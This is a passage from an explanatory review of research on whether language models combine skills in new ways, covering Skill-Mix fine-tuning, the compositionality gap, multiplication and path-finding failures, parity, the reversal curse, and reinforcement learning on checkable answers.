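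The team trained two chatbots, LLaMA-2 (13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), on these texts and then asked them to combine held-out skills on new topics. LLaMA-2's score on single skills rose from 46 to 96 percent, and Mistral's from 85 to 97 percent. Scores on combinations also rose substantially. The ranges in the table are the scores expected after training if each skill succeeded independently of the others.

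| Held-out skills | LLaMA-2, before → after | If skills were independent | Mistral, before → after | If skills were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% → 78% | 82–92% | 48% → 86% | 86–94% |
| 3 | 4% → 37% | 63–88% | 8% → 49% | 70–91% |
| 4 | 1% → 9% | 46–85% | 1% → 26% | 54–89% |
| 5 | 0% → 2% | 33–82% | 1% → 13% | 40–86% |

The baseline is a range because each score counts the best of three texts. The upper end assumes that the three attempts always succeed or fail together, so the scores multiply. The lower end assumes that the attempts are independent. LLaMA-2's score of 96 percent on single skills then implies a success rate of about 66 percent per attempt, which gives 43 percent per attempt on a pair and 82 percent for the best of three.

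After training, both models came close to the baseline on pairs but fell far below it on larger sets. GPT-4's original scores follow the same pattern. If its skills were independent, its 94 percent on pairs would imply between 64 and 86 percent on sets of five, but it scored 36 percent. The length limit doesn't explain this, since it allows half a sentence per skill for pairs and more per skill for larger sets. Using one skill apparently makes it harder to fit in the others.

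A further test examined whether learning skills individually is enough to combine them. Training LLaMA-2 only on the single-skill texts raised its score on individual literary and rhetorical skills from 52 to 87 percent, but its score on pairs went from 17 to 15 percent. On held-out pairs, however, the same training raised LLaMA-2's score from 28 to 43 percent, and it raised Mistral's from 18 to 43 percent on pairs of the training skills. Training on combinations of two or three skills helped much more, and the gains carried over to larger combinations and to skills from other categories.

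Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general ability to combine skills, which they call a meta-skill. They point out that this goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers only combinations no larger than those in the training texts. The held-out combinations were absent from the new training data, but nobody knows whether they occurred in pretraining. So the examples may have taught the models a new ability, or drawn out one they had from pretraining but weren't using. Either way, a low score on *Skill-Mix* doesn't show that a model is too small to combine skills, because training on a few thousand examples raised these models' scores without making them larger.

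The results are also consistent with Arora and Goyal's suggestion that texts with more skills teach better. LLaMA-2 scored 11 percent at combining four skills from the full list after training on 8,000 texts with up to three skills, but only 1 percent after training on about 10,000 texts with at most two. The overall improvement was similar when Claude 3 Opus, a model from another company, did the grading, so GPT-4's bias toward texts like its own doesn't fully explain it.

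### Two hops in one step

Questions with a single right answer avoid the grading problem. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues gave GPT-3 models questions that require combining two facts. The models often gave both facts correctly when asked for them separately but got the combined question wrong. Among the questions for which a model got both facts right, the share it still answered incorrectly is what they called the compositionality gap.

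Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models on 18 kinds of task. In one, the model had to give the birth year of a song's singer, going from "Heartbreak Hotel" to Elvis Presley to 1935. In others, it had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, or add 100 to a number and double the result. The prompt gave ten solved examples, and most of the models had to answer without writing down the middle step.

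If a model could apply its two abilities independently, the gap would be close to zero, since the measure includes only cases where the model gets each hop right on its own. On four of the tasks, the gap was 72 percent for Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters and 39 percent with 405 billion. For the OLMo 2 models, it fell from 74 percent at 1 billion parameters to 49 percent at 32 billion. Scale helps, but the gains shrank at each step, and Llama 3 didn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

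Part of the gap may come from difficulty inferring the task from the examples. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* describes related experiments from 2025, in which prompts taught skills through examples. The results suggest that success depends on recognizing the composition and matching each skill to the right step. A model that knows Elvis sang a particular song and knows his birth year could still fail if it doesn't recognize that the task is to give the singer's birth year.

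A correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined skills. Khandelwal and Pavlick read the activations at each layer of Llama 3's 3-billion-parameter model as if that layer were about to produce the next token. When the model had to give a word's antonym in Spanish, the English antonym appeared before the Spanish one. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared, even when the year was right. The model seems to have gone directly from the film to the year, perhaps because its training had already linked them.

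Accuracy was only weakly related to which route the model took. This method of reading the activations can miss information that a model stores in another form, although a second method gave similar results. The direct route is a problem for Arora and Goyal's argument because a film and a year that the model has already associated are not a new combination. These tests use well-known facts, and without the training data nobody can tell how many of the pairs were new.

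### Written steps and longer problems

Writing out the middle step turns one hard answer into two easier ones. Khandelwal and Pavlick's results for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, suggest that this helps. OpenAI's o4-mini, allowed up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, had a gap of 18 percent, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o, which answered directly. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a gap of 31 percent, compared with 41 percent for its ordinary model. The paired models also differ in their training, so written steps may not account for the whole difference.

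Earlier results with written steps were much worse. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on three tasks: multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list so that no two are adjacent and their sum is as high as possible. For multiplication, they used about 1.8 million question-and-answer pairs. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Training it on fully worked solutions instead gave the same result.

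The larger problems were absent from this training, but they differ from Arora and Goyal's combinations because they need the same few operations many more times, in a longer chain. Accuracy on them was also much lower than multiplying the accuracies of the separate steps would predict. If a model gets 99 percent of three-by-three-digit multiplications right, the same error rate per step should leave it right about 98 percent of the time on four-by-four-digit problems, which have 16 one-digit multiplications instead of nine.

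Dziri and colleagues found signs that the models were matching patterns. Correct answers were more common when parts of the calculation had appeared in training. On four-by-two-digit multiplication problems, a size absent from training, 82.3 percent of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working, so the written steps can't have produced those answers.

They also argue mathematically that such models may have an inherent limit. If each step can fail independently and mistakes rarely cancel out, the chance of a correct result falls exponentially as the problem grows. This is the independent-success baseline again. It implies that long problems need very reliable steps, but it doesn't set a fixed limit, because it doesn't show that scaling can't make steps that reliable.

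A program around the model, known as a harness, can also do some of the combining. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) compared a language model on its own with the same model inside several harnesses. In the most successful harness, the model writes code that cuts a long document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and collects the answers, so the model never reads the document whole.

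They trained each system on short tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. In one task, the system had to classify questions scattered through a text of up to 32,000 tokens in training and 256,000 in the test. The model on its own often scored higher during training, but its gains carried over poorly to the longer tasks. With the best harness, scores on the long versions closely followed those on the short ones. The learned strategy also transferred between subjects, for example from sorting questions by type to detecting spam.

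Zhang and colleagues explain that each copy of the model is given only a short, familiar problem, even when the whole task is new. The model contributes by writing the code that divides up the work, but the code then carries out the combination exactly, however many pieces there are. Such success is good evidence of what a complete system can do, but weak evidence that predicting text gave the network itself a bias toward new combinations.

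### Networks trained with known combinations missing

None of these tests used a model whose training data the researchers fully controlled. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) instead trained networks from scratch on artificial tasks, so they knew exactly which combinations were missing.

Each of their tasks mixes a few modules from a fixed list. A module is a grid of numbers, and a weighted sum of several grids defines a small network. The learner, a plain feedforward network, receives an input and a description of the task and must predict that network's output. With 32 modules and six in each task, there are about 906,000 possible sets of modules. In some experiments, the team left 99.9 percent of the possible tasks out of training and tested the learner on those.

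With enough training tasks, the networks almost perfectly predicted the outputs of tasks left out of training. In a version with 16 modules and three per task, their predictions explained 100 percent of the variation in the outputs when the task description listed the modules, and 97 percent when it gave only solved examples. The number of training tasks they needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did consistently better, given enough data.

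This is the clearest case here of an inductive bias in the strict sense, because the training tasks don't determine the outputs of the missing tasks. Larger networks generalized better, even though they have more room to memorize. Redhardt and colleagues take this as evidence that deep networks are biased toward simple solutions. They prove that a simple solution exists whose neuron count grows in proportion to the number of modules, while memorizing every task would take exponentially more neurons. Smaller networks may also fit their training tasks less well, so the improvement with size may partly reflect capacity rather than a stronger bias.

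The result depends on which combinations the training data include. Every module must appear in at least one task, and the modules must not split into groups that are never mixed with each other. If some tasks mixed only modules 1 to 8 and the others only modules 9 to 16, the learner would have no basis for mixing modules from both groups.

The product baseline doesn't apply to this experiment, because the outputs are numbers that can be nearly right, and the modules are added together rather than applied in sequence. Adding is also an easy way to combine them. In the song question, the second step can't begin until the first has produced the singer, so a network that answers immediately has to complete both steps in order within its limited number of layers. A network that can add modules in new combinations may therefore still fail when it has to apply them in sequence.

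### Why scale helps in some tests and not in others

Size helped less in other experiments with missing combinations. *COGITAO*, a set of visual puzzles that combine simple transformations of a grid, was partly a test of Redhardt and colleagues' claim. In the 2025 paper, models with 1, 5 and 25 million parameters, each trained on 100,000 examples, did about equally well on new combinations. Size alone clearly isn't sufficient, but the two results may be compatible, since Redhardt and colleagues saw gains only with enough data and tested networks of up to about 100 million parameters.

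More data of the same kind may not be enough either. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) changed the amount of data separately from its variety and found that variety drove success on new combinations of visual concepts. This fits Redhardt and colleagues' condition on the training tasks and Zhao and colleagues' finding that models learned more from fewer texts with richer combinations. Scaling laws measure data by the number of tokens, but a billion more tokens about algebra and calculus would include no examples that connect either subject with sonnets.

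Scale had mixed effects in older work on turning questions into formal database queries. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that more training data kept reducing errors on new combinations, but that these combinations remained difficult at every training set size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues in which larger models fine-tuned for the task did no better, or even worse, on new combinations than smaller ones. When the models learned from examples in the prompt, larger ones did better, although smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

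One possible reason is that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples lets a large model fit their peculiarities, while prompting doesn't change the pretrained parameters. If so, the gain with prompts is closer to what Arora and Goyal predict, since their claim is about pretraining. But the pretraining text may already have contained similar combinations, and a larger model would remember more of them. To rule this out, researchers would have to pretrain language models of several sizes on text in which two ordinary skills are each common but never occur together, then compare each model's success rate on the pair with the product of its success rates on the separate skills.

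## Complex skills that a falling loss can leave unlearned

A language model's loss can keep falling without the model learning a complex skill, even when the skill is common enough in the training text and the model is large enough to learn it. Researchers have shown several ways this can happen, mostly on small artificial tasks where they control the training text.

### Behaviour that the loss doesn't measure

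Prediction loss is an average over text that occurs, so a model's response to a prompt that never occurs has no effect on it. In *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) tested such prompts on small transformers trained on strings of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, such as *aabb*. These strings follow two rules: the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s are equal, and no *a* comes after a *b*. They gave the models eight-letter prompts that no correct string could begin with, and checked whether the completed strings still had equal numbers. To take a shorter example, *abaa* breaks the second rule, but a model can still satisfy the first by adding *bb*.

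The models did this on 43.7 percent of the prompts, although nothing in their training rewarded it. The team also trained two other versions with extra examples of broken strings, which ended with unequal numbers of letters in one version and equal numbers in the other.

| Training | Validation loss | Broken prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Extra strings with unequal numbers | 0.0223 | 0% |
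| Extra strings with equal numbers | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are only roughly equal, and the version that kept the rule best also has the lowest loss. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the experiment, because a string with zero probability adds nothing to the average loss, whatever the model writes after it. The 20 ordinary training runs, which differed only in their random seed, also ranged from 34 to 63 percent.

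Most real prompts are unlikely but not impossible, so the team also considered text with a very small probability. They chose in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American" and a third name, a model with this ability continues with a nationality.

Their proof starts from an artificial distribution of text. Earlier work had shown that a perfect predictor of this text learns from the examples in its prompt once there are enough of them. Reizinger and colleagues construct a second predictor that makes the same predictions except after prompts with exactly $n$ examples and a new question. After those prompts, it shifts just enough probability from the best answer to the second-best to make the second-best the most likely.

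Suppose the perfect predictor assigns 90 percent probability to the right answer and 10 percent to a wrong one, while the altered predictor assigns them 49.9 and 50.1 percent. The altered predictor's first choice is wrong, and its excess loss is about 0.37 on each such prompt. If one text in a million has this form, the average excess loss is about 0.0000004 per text. Prompts with $n$ examples become exponentially rarer as $n$ grows, so we can bring the altered predictor as close to the minimum loss as we like by choosing a large enough $n$.

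The altered predictor is artificial. It still learns from prompts with fewer than $n$ examples, and the proof gives no reason to think that training would produce it. But its loss is almost the same as the perfect predictor's, so something other than the loss must explain why trained models don't end up like it. A preference for simple rules would be enough, because the altered predictor needs a special exception for one length of prompt.

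This supports the last step of Arora and Goyal's argument, which attributes success on unseen cases to an inductive bias of the learner. It doesn't contradict their theorem, because the theorem gives almost no weight to text that almost never occurs. But it counts against the claim that a scaling law measures the bias, because models with nearly equal losses can behave very differently on cases the training text leaves open.

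### A shortcut that uses up the training signal

A model can also fail at a skill that would lower its loss, because training finds something easier first. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a path-finding task to show this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Several arms lead out from a start node, and the goal is the last node of one arm. The model receives all the links in random order, plus the start and the goal, and must write out the path from start to goal.

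The only choice is which arm to take. A simple way to find the right arm is to work backwards from the goal, since only one link leads into each node. The model can then write the path forwards.

But during training, a language model predicts each token from the *correct* tokens before it (teacher forcing). To predict the second node of the arm, it only needs to find the link that leads on from the first, which it has already been given. This shortcut works for every node except the first, so only the loss on the first node pushes the model to learn to work backwards.

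Suppose there are five arms of four nodes each. A model that guesses evenly among the 20 nodes has a loss of 3.00 per node. A model that uses the shortcut guesses evenly among the five arms, so its loss is 1.61 on the first node of the path and zero on the other three, for an average of 0.40. That is 87 percent lower, but the model still picks the right arm only one time in five.

Bachmann and Nagarajan observed roughly this. They trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, on 200,000 graphs until the models made no mistakes on the training graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did about as well as choosing an arm at random. When given the first node of a wrong arm, they nearly always followed that arm to its end, except on graphs with many arms, where training was difficult.

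The models could learn the task when they had to write the path backwards, from goal to start. Even those trained from scratch did far better, because every step was then a single lookup. Another experiment hid the correct path during training, so that the model had to predict all the path's nodes from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't fit even the training data.

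Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but didn't test, that the same thing happens with stories. A novelist may have to decide on a character's past before writing the opening conflict, even though readers learn about that past later. A model that sees the conflict and the past can predict the resolution without learning how to plan all three.

Frydenlund (2025) disputes their diagnosis in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. His models also failed at the original task, even with only nine nodes and 100 million fresh training examples. But they could learn small graphs with ordinary next-token training after minor changes to the task. In one version, the goal could be any node on the arm instead of only the last. The model needs one lookup when the goal is next to the start, and only one more when it is two steps away. The shortcut is still available, so it can't be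 the whole reason for the failure. Frydenlund concludes that the original task is hard because it contains no easier versions of itself.

Varying the length of the arms also helped, and so did training on branching trees before testing on the original graphs. In another experiment, the models had to begin by listing the first and last node of each arm. This doesn't require choosing an arm, yet they learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. The hard part seems to be tracing an arm through the shuffled links rather than planning.

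None of Frydenlund's changes kept working as the graphs grew, and he cites similar trouble with more general graphs. He still expects the problem to be weaker in complex real tasks. This is plausible because ordinary text includes short arguments as well as long ones, but his experiments didn't include ordinary text.

Changing the training objective also helps. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports success rates close to 100 percent on every graph shape tested when the model was also trained to predict its own next internal state. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), small transformers trained to predict two tokens ahead learned to work backwards from the goal. So a network that fails to learn a skill through next-token prediction may still learn it from the same examples with a different objective.

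### Skills with no reward for partial progress

The first node of the path is hard to learn partly because the model gets no credit for a partly correct procedure. If it traces the arm back correctly for three steps and makes a mistake on the fourth, its answer will probably be wrong. With ten candidate operations at each of four steps, there are 10,000 possible procedures, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a learner without partial credit has to search through them by brute force.

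Parity, the odd-or-even problem from the scaling-law theories, is the clearest example. Suppose the answer depends on 25 positions in a 50-bit string, and a model has identified 24 of them. The remaining bit is equally likely to be zero or one, and changing it reverses the answer. The model therefore can't do better than guessing, and its loss is still 0.69, the same as if it had learned nothing.

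Nor does the loss show which way to go. Training follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters lower the loss. Any two parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so the gradient is almost the same whichever rule is correct. With 25 relevant positions out of 50, there are about 126 trillion candidates. (The earlier version, with three relevant positions out of 32, had only 4,960, and ordinary networks could learn it.)

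Kim and Suzuki (2024) made this precise in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* by extending an earlier impossibility result to training on a finite set of examples. They showed that if the gradients contain tiny worst-case errors, no gradient method can solve a randomly chosen parity problem in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the string. The obstacle is the way neural networks learn, because the data do contain the answer. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, can find the positions from about as many examples as there are bits.

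Including intermediate steps in the text removes this difficulty. For the string 1011, with every position relevant, the running parities are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each depends only on the previous parity and the current bit, so every step the model learns lowers the loss. Kim and Suzuki prove that a simple one-layer transformer can then learn any parity rule in a single update. Their network has the rule for combining two bits built in, so it only has to learn which two to combine. The proof also relies on teacher forcing, which badly hurt learning in the path-finding task because the correct earlier tokens let the model avoid the hard step. In the parity task, those tokens break the hard step into easy ones.

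*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for parity over all the bits of a string. Its guarantee is much better when the model writes intermediate steps.

Many complex skills are like parity in that one wrong step ruins the result of a long calculation. If writers publish only their final answers, a model may learn to predict everything around those answers without learning to calculate them. Its loss would keep falling, because the answers are a small part of the text. Worked solutions could make the skill learnable, even with the same number of tokens.

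### Facts learned in one direction

Suppose a model's training text often includes "Ada Brook composed *Winter Tide*", but never mentions the piece before its composer. The model learns to continue "Ada Brook composed" with "*Winter Tide*", and its loss on those words can fall to nearly zero, but the model may still fail to answer "Who composed *Winter Tide*?" In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to learn "B is A".

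That summary can mislead, because a model is correct not to reverse some statements. For example, "A sparrow is a bird" doesn't imply that a bird is a sparrow. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the failure using pairs of inverse relations, such as "composed" and "was composed by".

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested models on artificial facts and concluded that the failure is caused by word order, not by a failure to understand that these relations are inverses. Models that saw facts in both orders during training answered forward and reverse questions about equally well. The paper also cites evidence that diffusion language models, which don't have to generate text from left to right, are less sensitive to word order.

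The reversal curse still affects ordinary next-token models, but researchers know several ways to reduce it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for left-to-right models. The problem is probably smaller for well-known facts, because people write about them in both orders.

In Arora and Goyal's argument, the reversal curse would count as an inductive bias that makes generalization worse. "A is B" and "B is A" state the same fact, so a learner could treat a sentence in one order as evidence for the other, but left-to-right models tend not to. Similarly, models can fail to combine facts. Kim and Suzuki cite a 2024 analysis by Zhu and colleagues in which a one-layer transformer learned to go from A to B and from B to C, but couldn't go directly from A to C.

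### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Most recent reasoning models are also trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes successful attempts more likely. This can be as simple as next-token training on the model's own attempts, with more weight on the successful ones, but it rewards correct answers rather than accurate prediction of what people write.

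Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) showed the difference with parity in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They trained a transformer on examples with 50-bit strings, a quarter of which included every intermediate step while the rest gave only the final answer. After millions of examples, the transformer was still right only half the time when it always wrote its most likely next token.

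The model had nevertheless learned the method. When the researchers sampled its answers according to their probabilities, it wrote out the steps a quarter of the time and was then right, and otherwise guessed. Its overall accuracy was therefore

$$0.25 \times 100\% + 0.75 \times 50\% = 62.5\%.$$

Its most likely answer was a guess because it had also learned how often people show their steps. A worked answer starts with the first bit. A bare answer is a single bit, which from the model's point of view matches the first bit half the time. Once the model has written that bit, the probability that more steps follow is

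$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75/2} = 40\%,$$

so it stops. It would continue only if more than a third of the training examples included the steps, which is also the threshold the researchers found in their experiments.

Reinforcement learning changes this balance quickly. Answers with worked steps are always right, while answers without steps are right only half the time. If the model trains only on its correct attempts, the share of answers with steps therefore rises from 25 to 40 percent in the first round, already above one third, and then to 57 and 73 percent in the next two. In the experiments, accuracy rose to 100 percent after very little of this training, and the answers grew from one token to 50.

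Here reinforcement learning brought out a method that the model had already learned from next-token training. Tsilivis and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could fail if it began too early, so it depended on that earlier stage. But they estimated that next-token prediction alone would have needed an unreasonable amount of training to reach the same result on strings of this length.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates new combinations

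Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does more than amplify what a model can already do. Some studies conclude that it doesn't, since a model that never produces a correct answer never receives a reward. Others find that trained models solve problems that the original model couldn't solve even in many attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes both positions and argues for the second. It proposes that training makes the separate steps reliable enough for the model to complete long solutions that it never produced before.

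Suppose a problem needs eight steps and a model gets each right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem on average once in 256 attempts, so 100 attempts would probably all fail. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90 percent, it solves the problem 43 percent of the time. Improvement on the independent steps is enough to produce this gain, even though it looks like a new ability. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to call more reliable steps a new skill.

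Experiments that withhold a combination of skills are more informative. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models individual functions such as $f$ and $g$, but not the combination $f(g(x))$. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning then helped the models acquire the unseen combination and apply what they had learned to new settings.

*Select and Improve* (2026) tested models on chains of algebra problems, in which later problems depend on earlier answers. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five problems if the model had already studied chains of two. It brought no improvement if the model had studied only single problems, even though the model had all the separate skills and the reinforcement learning itself used longer chains. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

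*OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills, then tested them on problems that need two together. The models often scored above 69 percent on the separate skills but almost always failed to combine them. They succeeded only with skills that were conceptually close. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills wasn't always enough for the combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems improved accuracy on three-part ones.

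These results are less contradictory if the outcome depends on the model that training starts from. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove that a model can learn a combination efficiently from final answers alone when correct intermediate steps clearly improve its chance of success. If they don't, training may settle on a worse procedure. In some cases, the quality of the original model determines which happens. A model that can't yet use the result of its first step gains little from getting that step right, which may be why the two-part examples mattered so much.

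In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. From 3, 4, 5 and 6, for example, a player can make 20 as $(6+4)\times(5-3)$. After training, the models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and problems whose solutions had a structure that was new to them. This is evidence that they recombined skills rather than just producing longer answers.

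The models learned balanced expressions like the one above before deeply nested ones, however, and they remained weak on those with most of their operations on the right, such as $6-(5-(4-3))$. A model that writes this from left to right has to choose the 6 before it has written the rest, which may be the same difficulty as choosing the correct arm in the path-finding task.

*Primitives and Paths* also describes a 2025 study by Qin and colleagues, who separated planning from carrying out a plan. Reinforcement learning mostly made their models more reliable on problems they already knew how to solve, but weak planning still limited them on newer kinds of problem. On present evidence, reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine skills, but it does this much more reliably when the model can already combine some.

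The scaling laws in Arora and Goyal's argument describe only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. When a current reasoning model solves a problem that needs many skills, its success may be partly due to the reinforcement learning that followed pretraining, or to the steps it writes before answering.

Testing this claim would require models trained only to predict the next token. Researchers would also have to choose their tests carefully. In the parity experiment, such a model seemed to be guessing when researchers checked only its most likely answer, although it could already solve the problem whenever it wrote out the steps.
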